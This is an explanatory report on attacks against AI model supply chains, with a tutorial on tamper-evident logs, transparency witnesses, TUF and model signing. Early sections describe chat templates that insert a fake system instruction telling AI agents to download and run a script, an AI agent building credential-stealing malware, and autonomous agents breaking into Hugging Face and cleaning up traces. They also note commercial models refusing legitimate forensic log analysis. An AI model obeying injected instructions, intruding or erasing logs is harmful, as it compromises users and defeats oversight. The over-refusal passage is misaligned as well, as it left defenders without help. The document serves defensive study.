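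Malspark ran its scan on the day the trigger appeared, and both models were still online the next day. Antivirus software and Hugging Face's usual scanners for unsafe model files had raised no alert.

A check made only at first download can easily miss this kind of staging. A company that read the templates on 23 November would have found nothing wrong. If it then approved the model by name, its machines could have downloaded the malicious version three days later without another review. To prevent this, approval would have to apply to one exact file, identified by its hash, and each change would need a new review. A GGUF file includes the template, so replacing the template changes the file's hash even when the weights stay the same.

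A more thorough first check could have caught the hidden program before the trigger arrived. Malspark has released a scanner that looks for suspicious templates and for unexpected data after the weights. People who downloaded the early version and never updated it are safe from the automatic prompt but still have the program on their disks.

HiddenLayer, an AI security company, analysed another Hugging Face repository whose code fetched its commands from a public text-hosting page. The attacker could change those commands without changing the repository, so a file could pass review and later do harm while its hash stayed the same.

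Malspark's headline overstated the harm by describing the downloads as more than 2,400 victims. Mir2k models downloaded before 26 November had no trigger, and anyone who downloaded one later still had to paste the line into PowerShell. The other account's three models, with 482 downloads between them, affected only users who had given an AI agent permission to run commands. When a message contained "What is", their template inserted a fake system instruction telling the agent to download and run a script.

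Both accounts changed what a model did, although their aim was to get ordinary malware onto a computer. The three models that respond to "What is" have a backdoor triggered by that phrase. But the attackers put that behaviour in the template and did not change the learned weights, so anyone who read the template could see it. Malspark examined 572,184 templates without running any models. Its scan could not have found behaviour hidden in the weights, so its count of five covers only one crude kind of attack.

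### Models that were only programs

Some malicious "models" on Hugging Face contain no working model. *Reverse Shell Malware Disguised as Qwen2 Model on Hugging Face* (halaali198, March 2026) describes a supposed language model that consisted of a 10-kilobyte file giving an attacker control of the computer that loaded it. Users had downloaded it 108 times in three days. Every scanner on the site had either passed the file or not yet checked it.

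An AI agent built a similar trap in November. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) reports findings from the software security company JFrog. On 24 November a new account published what looked like a small version of Meta's Llama model. Its files were a credential stealer, which ran if a user enabled the setting that lets a model repository run its own code. The stealer sent what it collected to a Hugging Face repository that the attacker controlled, so the traffic went to a site that many AI developers' machines contact anyway.

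The stealer ran on the machine used for the upload 14 seconds later. It published the agent's access key and database password, which is how JFrog learned that an AI agent was doing the work. Five hours later the same account, under a new name, published a second model with no weights, and Hugging Face showed no warning. Hugging Face disabled all 13 of the account's repositories that day. JFrog found no sign of a real victim, and nobody has identified the person directing the agent.

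Both traps exploited users' willingness to run a stranger's code because it was labelled as a model. A hash or signature would not have helped, because the attackers had published the files themselves. Stopping the attacks would have required a reviewer to read the code or a loading tool to refuse to run it.

### The intrusion at Hugging Face

Hugging Face distributes other people's models from its own systems, so an intruder there could do more damage than a dishonest user. On 16 July 2026 the company announced that an autonomous AI agent system had broken into part of its production infrastructure. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) traces the entry to a malicious dataset, which exploited two flaws to run its own code on a machine that processes user-uploaded datasets. The agents then collected credentials and moved into several internal systems.

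The company did not then know which model was behind the attack. Later that month, Forlini (2026) reported in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* that OpenAI's models were responsible. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* counts roughly 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July. On 12 July the agents were working in the internal network and source control, the system that stores a company's code. Their actions on the last day included cleanup.

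Hugging Face reported that its container images and published packages, the software it ships to others, were "verified clean". It made a weaker claim about public models, datasets and hosted applications, saying it had found "no evidence of tampering". Hugging Face did not explain in its disclosure how it checked either group. Staff could hardly have retested how each of the more than three million public models on the site behaved, so they presumably relied on access logs and file histories for the weaker claim.

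Dubach similarly points out in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that the absence of an unauthorised package does not show that the intruder lacked the access to ship one. This matters more when the intruder has removed traces of its activity. A search of the logs can support a finding of no tampering only if the intruder could not alter those logs.

Even so, the logs were Hugging Face's main source of information. A system that uses a language model to sort security alerts first flagged the intrusion. The company then had AI agents analyse more than 17,000 recorded events to work out the order of the attack, list the credentials it had touched and separate real damage from decoys. The company said this took hours rather than the usual days.

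The company first tried commercial models for this analysis, but their safety filters blocked requests containing real attack commands. It switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that it ran on its own machines, which also kept the stolen credentials in the logs from leaving the company. An organisation that plans to analyse its logs with AI should test beforehand whether the model will accept them.

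Breached.Company reports that OpenAI, JFrog, and the AI research organisations METR and Redwood Research, which investigated together, had also published accounts by late August, and that these agree with Hugging Face's on the forensic evidence. This agreement makes the general course of the intrusion well established, but it adds less to the assurance about public models, which depends on what Hugging Face was able to check.

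### Altered behaviour in production

There appears to be no public case of an AI company unknowingly serving customers a model whose weights an attacker had altered. The nearest confirmed examples of changed behaviour are the unauthorised edits to Grok's system prompt, which affected a production service, and the November templates, which affected people running models on their own computers. All of them changed the text surrounding a model and had effects that users could see.

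One possible reason is that attackers have had little need to alter a model. Stolen cloud keys and passwords can be used immediately or sold. SOCRadar found a broker on Telegram offering to sell data from the TeamPCP campaign. Changing a model's behaviour takes more skill and benefits the attacker only if someone later relies on the changed answers.

As with insiders, such attacks may also have happened without anyone noticing. McMahon found the LiteLLM malware because a programming mistake froze his laptop. If TeamPCP had used the same access to make the gateway alter an occasional reply, his laptop would not have frozen, and perhaps nobody would have reported the malware to PyPI.

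Attackers could use credentials stolen in one kind of attack to carry out the other. Boost Security lists a Hugging Face token among the secrets that BerriAI's scanner job could reach. A token with write permission can allow its holder to replace model files. There is no public sign that anyone used this token, and BerriAI says it replaced all the affected keys within days. But other organisations that appear in the stolen data may hold similar tokens, and in July the FBI warned that criminals were likely to use credentials from the campaign long after the original theft.

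## What tamper-evident logs can and cannot prove

Cryptographers have worked since the 1990s on keeping logs trustworthy after an intrusion like the one at Hugging Face. In the logs they designed, each new entry includes a hash that depends on all the earlier entries, so changing an earlier entry also changes the latest hash. The designs differ mainly in how much work it takes for other people to check that hash. With any of them, an administrator can still rewrite the log undetected if nobody outside the administrator's control has a copy of the hash.

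### A chain of four entries

Suppose Lee, an engineer, administers the machine that stores a company's models, and the machine's log has four entries. In a hash chain, each entry's hash covers both the entry's text and the previous hash. *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (Crosby and Wallach, 2009) gives the formula as Cᵢ = H(Cᵢ₋₁ ‖ Xᵢ), where Xᵢ is entry number i, Cᵢ is its hash and ‖ joins two pieces of data. The table shows how the chain changes when Lee replaces her own name with Kim's in entry 2. It uses invented four-character values instead of real hashes.

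| Original entry | Original hash | Hash after the edit |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Kim uploads model A | 7c1e | 7c1e |
| 2. Lee replaces model A with model B | b950 | 04d2 |
| 3. Kim approves the release | 3fa8 | e617 |
| 4. The serving machines load the model | d80b | 5b3c |

If Lee doesn't change the stored hashes, an auditor who recomputes the chain gets 04d2 for entry 2, while the log still contains b950. Because each hash depends on the one before it, entries 3 and 4 no longer match either, although Lee did not change their text.

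But Lee can also change the stored hashes. If she replaces them with the values in the last column, the log becomes a valid chain in which Kim made the replacement, and nothing inside it can reveal the edit. The first release of *BioFirewall* could not detect this kind of privileged rewrite. A colleague or another company that has kept the old final hash, d80b, can detect the change by comparing it with the new one, 5b3c.

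Cutting off the end of the log is even easier. Lee could delete entries 2, 3 and 4 and leave only Kim's upload. She would not have to recompute anything, because the start of a valid chain is itself a valid chain, and the shortened log would look as if less had happened. An outsider who knew that the log had four entries would notice that three were missing, but the count would not reveal the change if Lee put three harmless entries in their place. The hash d80b would expose both kinds of tampering. It is best to keep the count with the hash, so that an auditor can tell which point in a longer log to compare with the hash.

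An outside copy protects only the entries that existed when somebody made the copy. Once the log has grown to six entries, someone who has only d80b can't tell whether Lee has rewritten or deleted the last two.

*BioFirewall* can also compute its chain with a secret key, which defeats an attacker who can write to the storage but does not have the key. However, an administrator can often read the key from the same machine.

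### Keys that the machine erases

Destroying each key as soon as the machine has used it partly protects a log, because someone who steals today's key still cannot forge yesterday's records. This property is called forward security. Schneier and Kelsey built a log this way in *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines* (1998). Bellare and Yee worked on the same property in *Forward-Security in Private-Key Cryptography* (2001), whose first version also dates from 1998.

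The scheme needs two machines. The logging machine, which an attacker might one day take over, starts with a secret key A₀ and shares it with a trusted machine elsewhere. For each entry j, the logging machine computes the chain hash and then an authentication code, a short value that nobody can produce without the key Aⱼ. It then derives the next key and erases the current one:

Aⱼ₊₁ = H("Increment Hash", Aⱼ)

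Anyone who has one key can use this formula to compute the next key, but not the previous one. Suppose an intruder takes over the logging machine after entry 100. The machine now holds A₁₀₁, from which the intruder can compute A₁₀₂ and every later key. Forging entry 40 would require A₄₀, which the machine no longer holds. The trusted machine can recreate A₄₀ by starting from A₀ and applying the formula 40 times, so it can check the code on entry 40.

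Entries from 101 onwards are worthless as evidence because the intruder can make the machine write anything. Entry 100 is also at risk if the intruder arrives before the machine has erased that entry's key. The intruder can still delete older entries. No cryptographic method can prevent this, and Schneier and Kelsey suggest write-once disks and paper printouts as the remedy. The trusted machine discovers the deletion only when it next communicates with the logging machine.

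Schneier and Kelsey concede that their scheme would be unnecessary if the two machines had a constant, reliable connection, since the logging machine could send each entry to the other as it wrote it. They were thinking of devices such as electronic wallets, which are often offline. The servers that run a commercial AI model are nearly always connected, so their operator should usually send log entries to another machine as they are written and use forward security when the connection fails.

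Ten years later, Ma and Tsudik described two attacks on this design in *A New Approach to Secure Logging*. In a truncation attack, the intruder deletes the newest entries, and the trusted machine cannot tell how many there should have been. The other attack exploits the way a reviewer checks a log that is still on the logging machine. Suppose the trusted machine has received entries up to 50, the intruder breaks in at entry 80, and a reviewer asks for the log at entry 100. The intruder rewrites entries 51 to 79, recomputes the chain, and makes valid codes for everything from entry 80 onwards. The reviewer sends the trusted machine only the last hash and its code, which match. If the trusted machine later receives the whole log and checks each entry's code separately, it detects the forgery.

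Ma and Tsudik propose combining the log entries' authentication codes into a single running code and erasing the individual ones. An intruder who deletes the newest entries then has no valid code for the shorter log. But an administrator who saved a snapshot of the machine on Monday might have one. Restoring the snapshot on Friday would bring back Monday's log and its matching code, and only someone who knew the log had since grown would notice.

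Forward security therefore protects better against an intruder with a stolen password than against an administrator like Lee. It assumes the machine was secure until some moment of compromise, but Lee may have set it up and copied A₀ on the first day. Schneier and Kelsey suggest an extension that would help against her, in which several machines regularly write each other's latest hashes into their own logs. To rewrite one log without leaving a contradiction, Lee would have to rewrite the others too, which is much harder if other people administer those machines.

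More elaborate schemes have not always been safer. *Security proofs prove non-failproof* (Gutmann, 2017) pointed to a paper that had just broken three secure logging schemes, all published with security proofs.

### Merkle trees

Hash chains are also expensive to check. To show that an old entry belongs to the log, the operator has to supply every hash between that entry and the latest one. For a random entry in a log of 80 million, Crosby and Wallach put this at 40 million hashes on average, or about 800 MB. They used a Merkle tree instead, which for eight entries looks like this:

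```
                    root
             /               \
         h1234               h5678
        /     \             /     \
      h12     h34         h56     h78
     /  \    /  \        /  \    /  \
    h1  h2  h3  h4      h5  h6  h7  h8
```

The bottom row contains the hashes of the eight entries. Each value above is the hash of the two below it, so h12 is the hash of h1 and h2 joined together, and the root depends on all eight entries. The computer adds a 0 in front of an entry before hashing it and a 1 in front of a pair of hashes, which prevents anyone from passing off a pair of hashes as an entry.

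To prove that entry 3 is in the log, the operator supplies an inclusion proof consisting of the hashes h4, h12 and h5678. The reader hashes entry 3 to get h3, combines it with h4 to get h34, combines that with h12 to get h1234, and combines that with h5678 to get a root. If this matches the root the reader already has, entry 3 is in the log at that position. If even one character of the entry has changed, the roots differ. The reader can check this without seeing the other seven entries.

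Doubling the size of the log adds one hash to the proof. The proof for a log of 80 million entries needs 27 hashes, because 2^26 is about 67 million and 2^27 is about 134 million. At 32 bytes per hash, the proof is 864 bytes.

Crosby and Wallach report an average of about 3,100 bytes for a log of that size. They used older 20-byte hashes but attached 20 bytes of searchable labels to each one. Their proofs also had to trace a path to the newest entry, not just the requested one, so they could contain up to 54 labeled hashes, or 2,160 bytes. The rest is presumably from encoding the tree, which can add many bytes. *Right to History* (Zhang, 2026), which describes a log for the actions of AI agents, reports 448-byte proofs at 10,000 entries, exactly 14 hashes of 32 bytes. *Lightweight Tamper-Evident Log Integrity Verification for IoT Edge Environments* (Yağız, Horasan and Yurttakal, 2026) reports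 an average of 1,006 bytes for proofs with the same number of hashes. All of these proofs are far smaller than 800 MB.

A consistency proof shows that a log has only grown since the auditor last checked it. Suppose an auditor saved the root when the log had six entries, and the log now has eight. The old root was the hash of h1234 and h56. The operator supplies h1234, h56 and h78. The auditor combines h1234 with h56 and checks that the result matches the saved root. The auditor then combines h56 with h78 to get h5678, combines h1234 with that, and checks the result against the new root. If both checks pass, the first six entries are unchanged. If Lee had altered entry 2 since the old root was saved, h1234 would need one value to produce the old root and another to produce the new one.

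Both proofs depend on the reader having an authentic root. Yağız and colleagues assume that the attacker cannot modify the stored root, which might be in a hardware security module or on a remote machine. Their system detected every altered entry in tests that corrupted between 1% and 50% of the log. The mathematics almost guarantees this result if the root is protected, so the tests are not evidence of what happens if an administrator can replace it. Zhang acknowledges that someone with full control of the computer could stop the logging program, change the stored records and rebuild the tree.

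Crosby and Wallach do not trust the log's operator, even at the start. The operator must sign every new root, and the people who add entries must pass the signed roots on to auditors, at least one of whom has to be honest. An operator who knows nobody will check a particular root can tamper with the entries under it. Auditors can check a random sample to save effort, but the sample has to be large. If they check one root in ten, an operator who cheats 50 times has about a 0.5% chance of escaping notice, while an insider who needs to falsify only one entry has a 90% chance.

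The same paper also covers deletion, since most organisations cannot keep every record forever. Anyone adding an entry can mark it to be kept, and the tree carries that mark into every value above the entry, where the hashes cover it. When the operator purges records, an auditor can check that no purged branch contained a marked entry. A quiet change to retention settings like Sharp's would then leave the operator unable to account for missing entries. This depends on entries being marked honestly and on auditors finishing any checks that need old entries before those entries are purged.

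### Different versions for different readers

Certificate Transparency, a system for publicly logging website certificates, put Merkle-tree logs into everyday use. A certificate links a website to its public key, and browsers accept certificates from a set of approved issuers, but a careless or hacked issuer can certify an impostor. The logs let website owners look for certificates they never requested. When an issuer submits a certificate, the log's operator returns a signed promise to add it within a fixed time, and a browser can accept that promise without waiting for an inclusion proof.

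Newer transparency logs require an inclusion proof, which shows that an entry is in the log. *Building a Transparent Keyserver* (Valsorda, 2025) describes a directory where people look up each other's encryption keys by email address. The lookup software rejects any key that comes without an inclusion proof. The directory's operator could still log a false key but could not remove it afterwards, and the owner of the address could find it by reading the log. This design is faster because users can rely on an entry before anyone has examined it, but the operator risks having a false entry exposed later.

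All of this assumes that everyone sees the same log. Suppose Lee runs a transparency log with seven entries and prepares two versions of entry 8. She shows the auditors a version that records the company's approval of model A, and the serving machines a version that records its approval of model B. Both trees are valid, and she has signed both roots. She can maintain this split view for years by extending the two versions separately, and each group will receive consistency proofs that pass. If the groups ever compare their roots for the same number of entries, the two signatures prove that she cheated.

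A-SIT, an Austrian IT security centre, lists several ways to arrange that comparison. In one, called gossip, readers exchange roots among themselves, but an attacker who controls a reader's network connection may be able to block the exchange. Independent witnesses avoid this problem by checking the root before anyone relies on it.

A witness is a service run by another organisation that stores the last root it saw from each log. Before publishing a new root, the operator sends the witness a consistency proof. If the proof passes, the witness adds its own signature, which the specification *tlog cosignature* defines as a statement that the witness has checked the root's consistency. An honest witness will never sign two conflicting versions, and readers reject any root without enough of these signatures. The witness stores only one root for each log and never needs to see the entries, so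 a company could use outside witnesses for a confidential audit log. If the entries are easy to guess, the company should add random data to each one before hashing it.

Witness signatures can rule out two conflicting versions of a log only if enough witnesses sign. In an example from Valsorda, a reader accepts a root with signatures from any 3 of 10 witnesses. Lee could then show one version to three witnesses and another to the remaining seven. To rule this out, the people who monitor the log must see signatures from at least 8 witnesses. Since 3 and 8 add up to 11, at least one of the 10 witnesses must then have signed both versions. If that witness is honest, the two versions are the same.

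More signatures are needed if some witnesses are dishonest. With n witnesses, of whom f will sign anything, a reader who needs k signatures is safe only if the monitors see m signatures such that k + m > n + f. In the example, Lee would have to corrupt three witnesses if the monitors require all 10 signatures, but only one if they require 8.

The directory that Valsorda built as a demonstration requires signatures from two of its three witnesses. One of the witnesses belongs to Geomys, Valsorda's organisation, which also runs the log. In principle, Geomys could sign two versions of the log and show a different one to each of the other witnesses, so that each version would have the two signatures it needs. A monitor that required all three signatures would catch this. An AI developer that sets up witnesses for its own log should not count any that it runs itself.

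Finding dependable witnesses is also difficult. Another of the three in Valsorda's example is a Google test service. Transparency.dev, a site about transparency logs, warns developers not to rely on Google's test witnesses for any reason and says they may disappear without notice. A shared public network of witnesses exists, but a company that wants to depend on a witness for years should agree terms with its operator.

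Witnesses check only that new entries have been added to the log without changing or removing earlier ones. Transparency.dev's *Transparency Logs* lists three checks on the log: that an entry is in it, that it has only grown, and that everyone sees the same entries. It treats checking whether the entries reveal wrongdoing as a separate task, which needs monitors who know what the entries should contain. For a log of model updates, somebody outside Lee's team has to read the approvals and ask whether each one really happened.

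### When the latest hash leaves every ten minutes

Many organisations would send the latest hash to an outside party on a schedule. Suppose they send one at 12:00 and the next at 12:10. If Lee swaps a model at 12:01, she has nine minutes to rewrite the log entries made since noon, and the 12:10 hash will then match her version. Once the true hash has been sent, any rewrite of the entries it covers will no longer match it.

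If Lee acts at a random moment, the average time left before the next hash is sent is five minutes. But Lee knows the schedule and can act just after a hash is sent, so the company should plan for the full ten minutes. Crosby and Wallach took their test data from thirteen departmental servers that together produced about ten entries a second. At that rate, 6,000 entries can still be changed just before each hash is sent, and a computer can rehash that many in well under a second.

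The Akhter case suggests how much this delay matters. About three minutes allegedly passed between the first deletion and the first question about clearing logs. If Muneeb Akhter had cleared the logs at that point, sending out a hash every ten minutes would have had only a 30% chance of covering the first deletion, while sending one every minute would have been certain to cover it.

Lee might also stop the hashes from being sent, so the recipient has to know when to expect each one and raise an alarm if it is late. If the recipient dismisses one missing hash as a network fault, the exposure doubles to twenty minutes.

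There is little technical reason to wait ten minutes. Valsorda set the directory's log to publish a new root up to once a second when it has new entries, and found that collecting the witnesses' signatures added less than a second. A sensitive action, such as replacing a model file, could wait until the witnesses had signed a root that covered the request. Lee would then have no time to erase the request after acting on it.

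An outside hash can prove that somebody changed the log, but it can't restore the original. If the 12:10 hash no longer matches, investigators know that at least one earlier entry is different or missing. The 32-byte hash doesn't show which entry it was or what it originally contained, so they also need a copy of the entries on a machine that Lee does not control.

### Blockchains or witnesses

Some developers prefer to put the latest root in a public blockchain, a ledger that thousands of computers maintain jointly. *Witnessing Sigstore’s transparency log from the Ethereum blockchain* describes a working example for Rekor, the log of the free software-signing service Sigstore. A program on a cheaper network connected to Ethereum receives each new root with the operator's signature and a consistency proof. That network records a hash of its own state on Ethereum. The post calls the combination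 potentially "the best of both worlds", because the log remains fast and cheap while its roots get the protection of a public blockchain.

Anchoring the root in a blockchain means nobody has to choose witnesses or trust them to stay independent. Lee might know someone at a witness organisation, or her employer might be its largest customer, but persuading the operators of a major blockchain to rewrite its history is far harder. An anchored root also gives good evidence of time, since every entry under it must have existed before the blockchain recorded the root. Crosby and Wallach also suggest publishing the root in a newspaper, which would give the same evidence.

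Sigstore chose a transparency log without a blockchain. Hinds and Torres-Arias defend this choice in *sigstore, blockchain vs transparency logs*, arguing that blockchains charge fees and require every user to keep a secret key safe, while Certificate Transparency's software had already withstood years of heavy use. They accept that decentralisation is a real advantage of blockchains but argue that blockchains are often less decentralised in practice. Many applications read Ethereum through one of a few companies, and Ethereum's developers agreed to change the ledger's history after a large theft.

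Most of these objections apply to using a blockchain as the log itself. They are weaker against anchoring, where a single operator pays to publish each short record (144 a day at ten-minute intervals) and ordinary users need no key. The objection about access still applies, because a reader who learns the state of the blockchain from a single company has to trust that company not to show a false one. The company could recreate the split view by showing different states to different readers.

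For an AI company's audit log, several witnesses that answer to different organisations are probably enough. They can respond within a second, and the company only needs to trust that not too many of them will conspire with its staff. A blockchain makes more sense where the parties can't agree on any witness, such as when rival companies or governments want to check each other's records. A company can also use both, since the program on the blockchain does the same job as a witness.

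### Missing and false entries

Like hash chains, trees and witnesses cannot detect events that no program logged or entries that were false when written. If Lee copies a model file by an unlogged route, every proof and signature will still be valid. Numbering the entries does not help, because the unlogged copy leaves no gap in the numbers. Zhang lists completeness among the guarantees of the agent log, but that guarantee covers only actions that pass through the logging program.

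If Lee replaces the model while logged in as Kim, an inclusion proof will later confirm that the log contains an entry naming Kim. Crosby and Wallach accept that a malicious client could insert garbage into the log. The permanent record may even help Lee if her colleagues assume that an unaltered entry must be true.

Operators who want to keep personal or confidential details out of a permanent log can store only a record's hash there and keep the record itself in an ordinary database. An insider can then delete the record and leave its hash. The tree still proves that a record existed, but nobody can recover its contents. Valsorda notes that monitors cannot distinguish an operator who has lost the original from one who refuses to hand it over.

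Other controls can reduce these risks. If different people administer the storage system and the serving machines, an auditor can compare the two sets of logs, and Lee would have to falsify both to hide a swap. A serving machine can also reject any model without an inclusion proof, so Lee must either log the compromised file or bypass the check.

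## What signed updates can and cannot prove

An inclusion proof shows that a model file is in the log. Before installing the file, a serving machine must also check that the right people approved it, that no newer release has replaced it, and that all the parts of the release belong together. An ordinary signature proves only the first of these. If a company withdraws a model because of a dangerous flaw, its old signature on that model is still valid.

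The Update Framework, or TUF, is an open specification for update systems that covers all of these checks. *Survivable Key Compromise in Software Update Systems* (Samuel, Mathewson and colleagues, 2010) describes the original design, which was based on the updater for the anonymity software Tor. TUF works the same way whatever the files contain, so a company can use it for model weights as well as ordinary programs.

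### The four TUF roles

TUF divides the authority to release an update among four roles, each with its own keys. Each role signs a small metadata file, and the serving machine checks these files before it accepts the model.

| Role | What its signed file contains | Where the keys should be |
|---|---|---|
| Root | The keys for every role, and how many signatures each role needs | Offline, with several people |
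| Targets | The size and hash of each file in a release | Offline |
| Snapshot | The current version number of every targets file | Offline if possible |
| Timestamp | The version and hash of the latest snapshot file | On a connected machine that signs automatically |

Staff install a trusted copy of the root file when they set up a serving machine. To look for an update, the machine first fetches any newer root files, one at a time. Each must have enough signatures from both the keys in the previous root file and the keys it lists, so nobody can introduce new root keys without using the old ones. The machine then fetches the timestamp, snapshot and targets files in that order and checks the signatures, version number and expiry date of each. Finally, it downloads the model and compares its size and hash with those in the targets file. If any check fails, it discards the new file and stops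 the update.

Version numbers prevent rollback attacks, in which an attacker offers a genuine but outdated release. Suppose the company has replaced model 7 because users could easily make it reveal customer data. An attacker who controls the download server sends model 7 with its original metadata, and all the signatures are valid. A machine that has already accepted later metadata will refuse the old metadata because its version number is lower. If the company wants to return to an old model, as OpenAI did in April 2025, it can sign new metadata that lists the old file and has a higher version number.

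In a freeze attack, the attacker keeps sending the metadata that a machine already has, so the machine gets no notice that a fix exists. Expiry dates limit how long this can last. If the timestamp file expires after a day, a machine that has received nothing newer by then can raise an alarm.

The snapshot file prevents mix-and-match attacks, which combine genuine files from different releases. One team might sign the metadata for a company's weights and another the metadata for its chat templates. If a new model needs a new template to refuse dangerous requests, an attacker could send the new weights with the old template. Both would have valid signatures, but their version numbers would not both match the ones in the snapshot file.

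These checks assume that the receiving machine is working properly. A machine started from a clean disk has no record of earlier versions, so it may accept an old release that has not yet expired. Samuel and colleagues also warn that an attacker who can change a machine's clock may be able to defeat the expiry check. Lee, the administrator in the earlier examples, could start the serving machines she runs from a clean disk or change their clocks.

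### What a stolen key allows

The damage an attacker can do with stolen keys depends on which roles the keys belong to. This table follows the analysis by Samuel and colleagues but uses the current role names. It applies to an attacker who can also answer the machines' requests for updates.

| Keys the attacker has | Malicious update | Freeze | Mix-and-match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timestamp | No | Until other metadata expires | No |
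| Timestamp and snapshot | No | Until other metadata expires | Yes |
| Targets | No | No | No |
| Timestamp, snapshot and targets | Yes | Until the root file expires | Yes |
| Root | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The row for the targets keys understates the risk if the attacker is an insider. Many organisations will automate the snapshot and timestamp signatures, and the signing program will then issue them for any new targets file it receives. If Lee holds the targets keys, she can submit a bad release in the normal way and get the other two signatures automatically.

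An attacker may not need to copy a key to misuse it. In 2008 an intruder got Red Hat's signing system to sign malicious versions of OpenSSH, a widely used remote login program. Red Hat believed that the key itself was safe because it was stored in custom hardware and could be extracted only by someone physically present. Samuel and colleagues treat the ability to have any file signed as equivalent to having the key. They also point out that Red Hat then had no secure way to make its users' machines reject the malicious packages. In TUF, the root keyholders can replace a compromised key by signing a new root file.

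TUF's 2010 design assumes that a project's internal procedures are secure and leaves them out of scope. TUF therefore protects mostly against outsiders who control the download server or steal some of the keys. Its main protection against an insider is that a role can require signatures from several people.

### Two signatures out of three

Suppose the targets role has three keys and requires signatures from any two. If each key has a 0.05 chance of compromise, independent of the others, the chance that an attacker gets two or more is:

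3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³ = 0.007125 + 0.000125 = 0.00725

If each of three signing keys has an independent 1 in 20 chance of being compromised, requiring two signatures lowers the chance that an attacker can sign an update to about 1 in 138, compared with 1 in 20 for a single key. The company can also lose one key and still release updates. Requiring all three signatures would lower the chance to 1 in 8,000, but then one lost key or one absent employee would stop every release.

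The calculation works only if the keys really are independent. The figures change quickly if they are not:

| Arrangement | Chance that an attacker can make two signatures |
|---|---|
| Three independent keys | 0.00725 |
| The same, but one administrator can reach all three and has a 0.01 chance of being dishonest or hacked | 0.0172 |
| Two of the keys are on one machine, which has a 0.05 chance of compromise | 0.05 |
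| Lee holds one key and has decided to attack | 0.0975 |

In the second row, the administrator accounts for more than half of the risk but is not on the list of keyholders. The arrangement in the third row is no safer than a single key, which is why Samuel and colleagues advise storing keys on separate systems under different passwords. In the last row, Lee needs only one of the other two keys, and the chance that at least one has been compromised is 1 − 0.95². The 0.05 is only an illustration, since the same paper says nobody can clearly quantify the risk to a key.

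Lee may not need a second key. If she prepares a release and Kim signs whatever hash appears on the screen, the file will have two valid signatures and only Lee will have examined it. The second signer should get the file separately, compute its hash and look at the test results before signing.

The root keys need the most care, because an attacker with enough of them can replace all the others. Repository Service for TUF's *Signing Keys*, a guide to running such a system, gives the example of an organisation with five root keys held by five people, all of whom must take part in the initial setup.

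### Provenance records

TUF can show that the release team approved a file, but not how the team produced it. A provenance record adds a signed statement of what went into the file and who or what built it. The usual format comes from in-toto, a framework in which each statement identifies a file by its hash and makes a claim about it. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) specifies what a claim about a build should contain. According to *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (2026), this includes the identity of the build service, the instructions and parameters, the environment variables and the hashes of everything the build depended on. SLSA 1.2 added levels for source code, which cover change history and the controls on changes.

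A serving machine can use these records to enforce a rule, such as accepting only models that the company's build service produced from its main repository. It would then reject a model that Lee built on her own computer, even if she had the password for uploading releases. The malicious LiteLLM releases, which the attackers probably uploaded directly, would have failed this kind of check.

The record is much stronger evidence if the build service writes and signs it without Lee's involvement. If she can edit the record or administer the service, the record is no better evidence than her own statement. An accurate record can also describe a harmful build. If Lee slips bad code into the main repository and a colleague approves it, the build service will correctly record that the model came from the main repository.

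*Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a paper from the industry group Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), extends signing to claims about a model's properties, such as its score on a test. The signature shows who reported the score and that nobody has changed it since. The score's accuracy still depends on the person who ran the test.

### Short-lived certificates and a public log

A signing key that stays valid for years can be stolen and misused at any point in that time. The signing service Sigstore avoids this risk by issuing certificates that expire within minutes. To sign a model, Lee logs in with her work account. Her computer creates a new pair of keys, and Sigstore issues a certificate that links the public key to her account. She signs the file, her computer deletes the secret key, and the signature is recorded in Sigstore's log, Rekor. Anyone who checks the signature later can see from the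 log that Lee made it before the certificate expired.

Whoever verifies a signed model has to know whose signature to expect. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML*, which announced version 1.0 of Sigstore's model-signing software, shows a verification command that includes the signer's claimed identity and the service that vouches for it. If a company's machines accepted any valid Sigstore signature, an attacker could get a model accepted by signing it with an ordinary email account.

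Short-lived certificates leave no old key to steal, but an intruder who takes over Lee's account can still sign updates in her name. The false signature stays in a log, where Lee or her employer can find it if they check. A company that wants to keep its unreleased models out of a public log can run a private copy of Sigstore. If Lee's team runs that copy, its log needs outside witnesses for the same reasons as any other log she controls.

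### Which files a model signature covers

A released model usually consists of many files. The OpenSSF Model Signing specification (OMS), from an open-source security foundation, covers them all with one signature. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) explains that the signer makes a manifest, which lists each file with its hash, and then signs the manifest. The list can include weights, configuration files, datasets and tokenizers, which split text into the units a model reads. The signature goes in a separate file, so signing does not alter the model. A company can sign with Sigstore, its own certificates or a plain key.

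Whether a signature covers the chat template and configuration depends on where they are stored and on the signer's settings. According to the documentation for Sigstore's *model_signing.hashing*, the signing software hashes every file in the model's folder except those belonging to the version-control system git. The signature therefore covers a template in that folder by default, including one inside a GGUF file. It does not cover a system prompt in a separate database or the program that runs the model. An edit like the ones to Grok's system prompt would leave an OMS signature valid unless the prompt was among the signed files.

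The signer can also tell the software to ignore particular files, such as a readme. This gives an insider an easy way to leave out a template and change it later. A reviewer should compare the manifest with a list of the files that can affect the model's behaviour, and serving machines should reject any file not in the manifest.

*Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) reports that developers often sign only the weights or the packaged program, then keep editing the templates and configuration. The paper describes an attack that exploits this gap, and says the attack fails if the developer signs everything in the release and the operator checks all of it when the model runs.

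CoSAI recommends verifying a model after download and again just before loading it into memory. If a machine checks the file only on Monday and loads it on Friday, an insider has four days to replace it.

### How many developers sign their models

Some large companies now sign their models. CoSAI reported in September 2025 that every model NVIDIA had published in its NGC catalogue since March of that year had an OMS signature. HiddenLayer, which helped write the OMS specification, also names Google's model-sharing site Kaggle as an adopter. IBM signs its Granite models but describes the feature as experimental. A signature offers protection only if someone checks it, and none of these sources gives the number of users who do.

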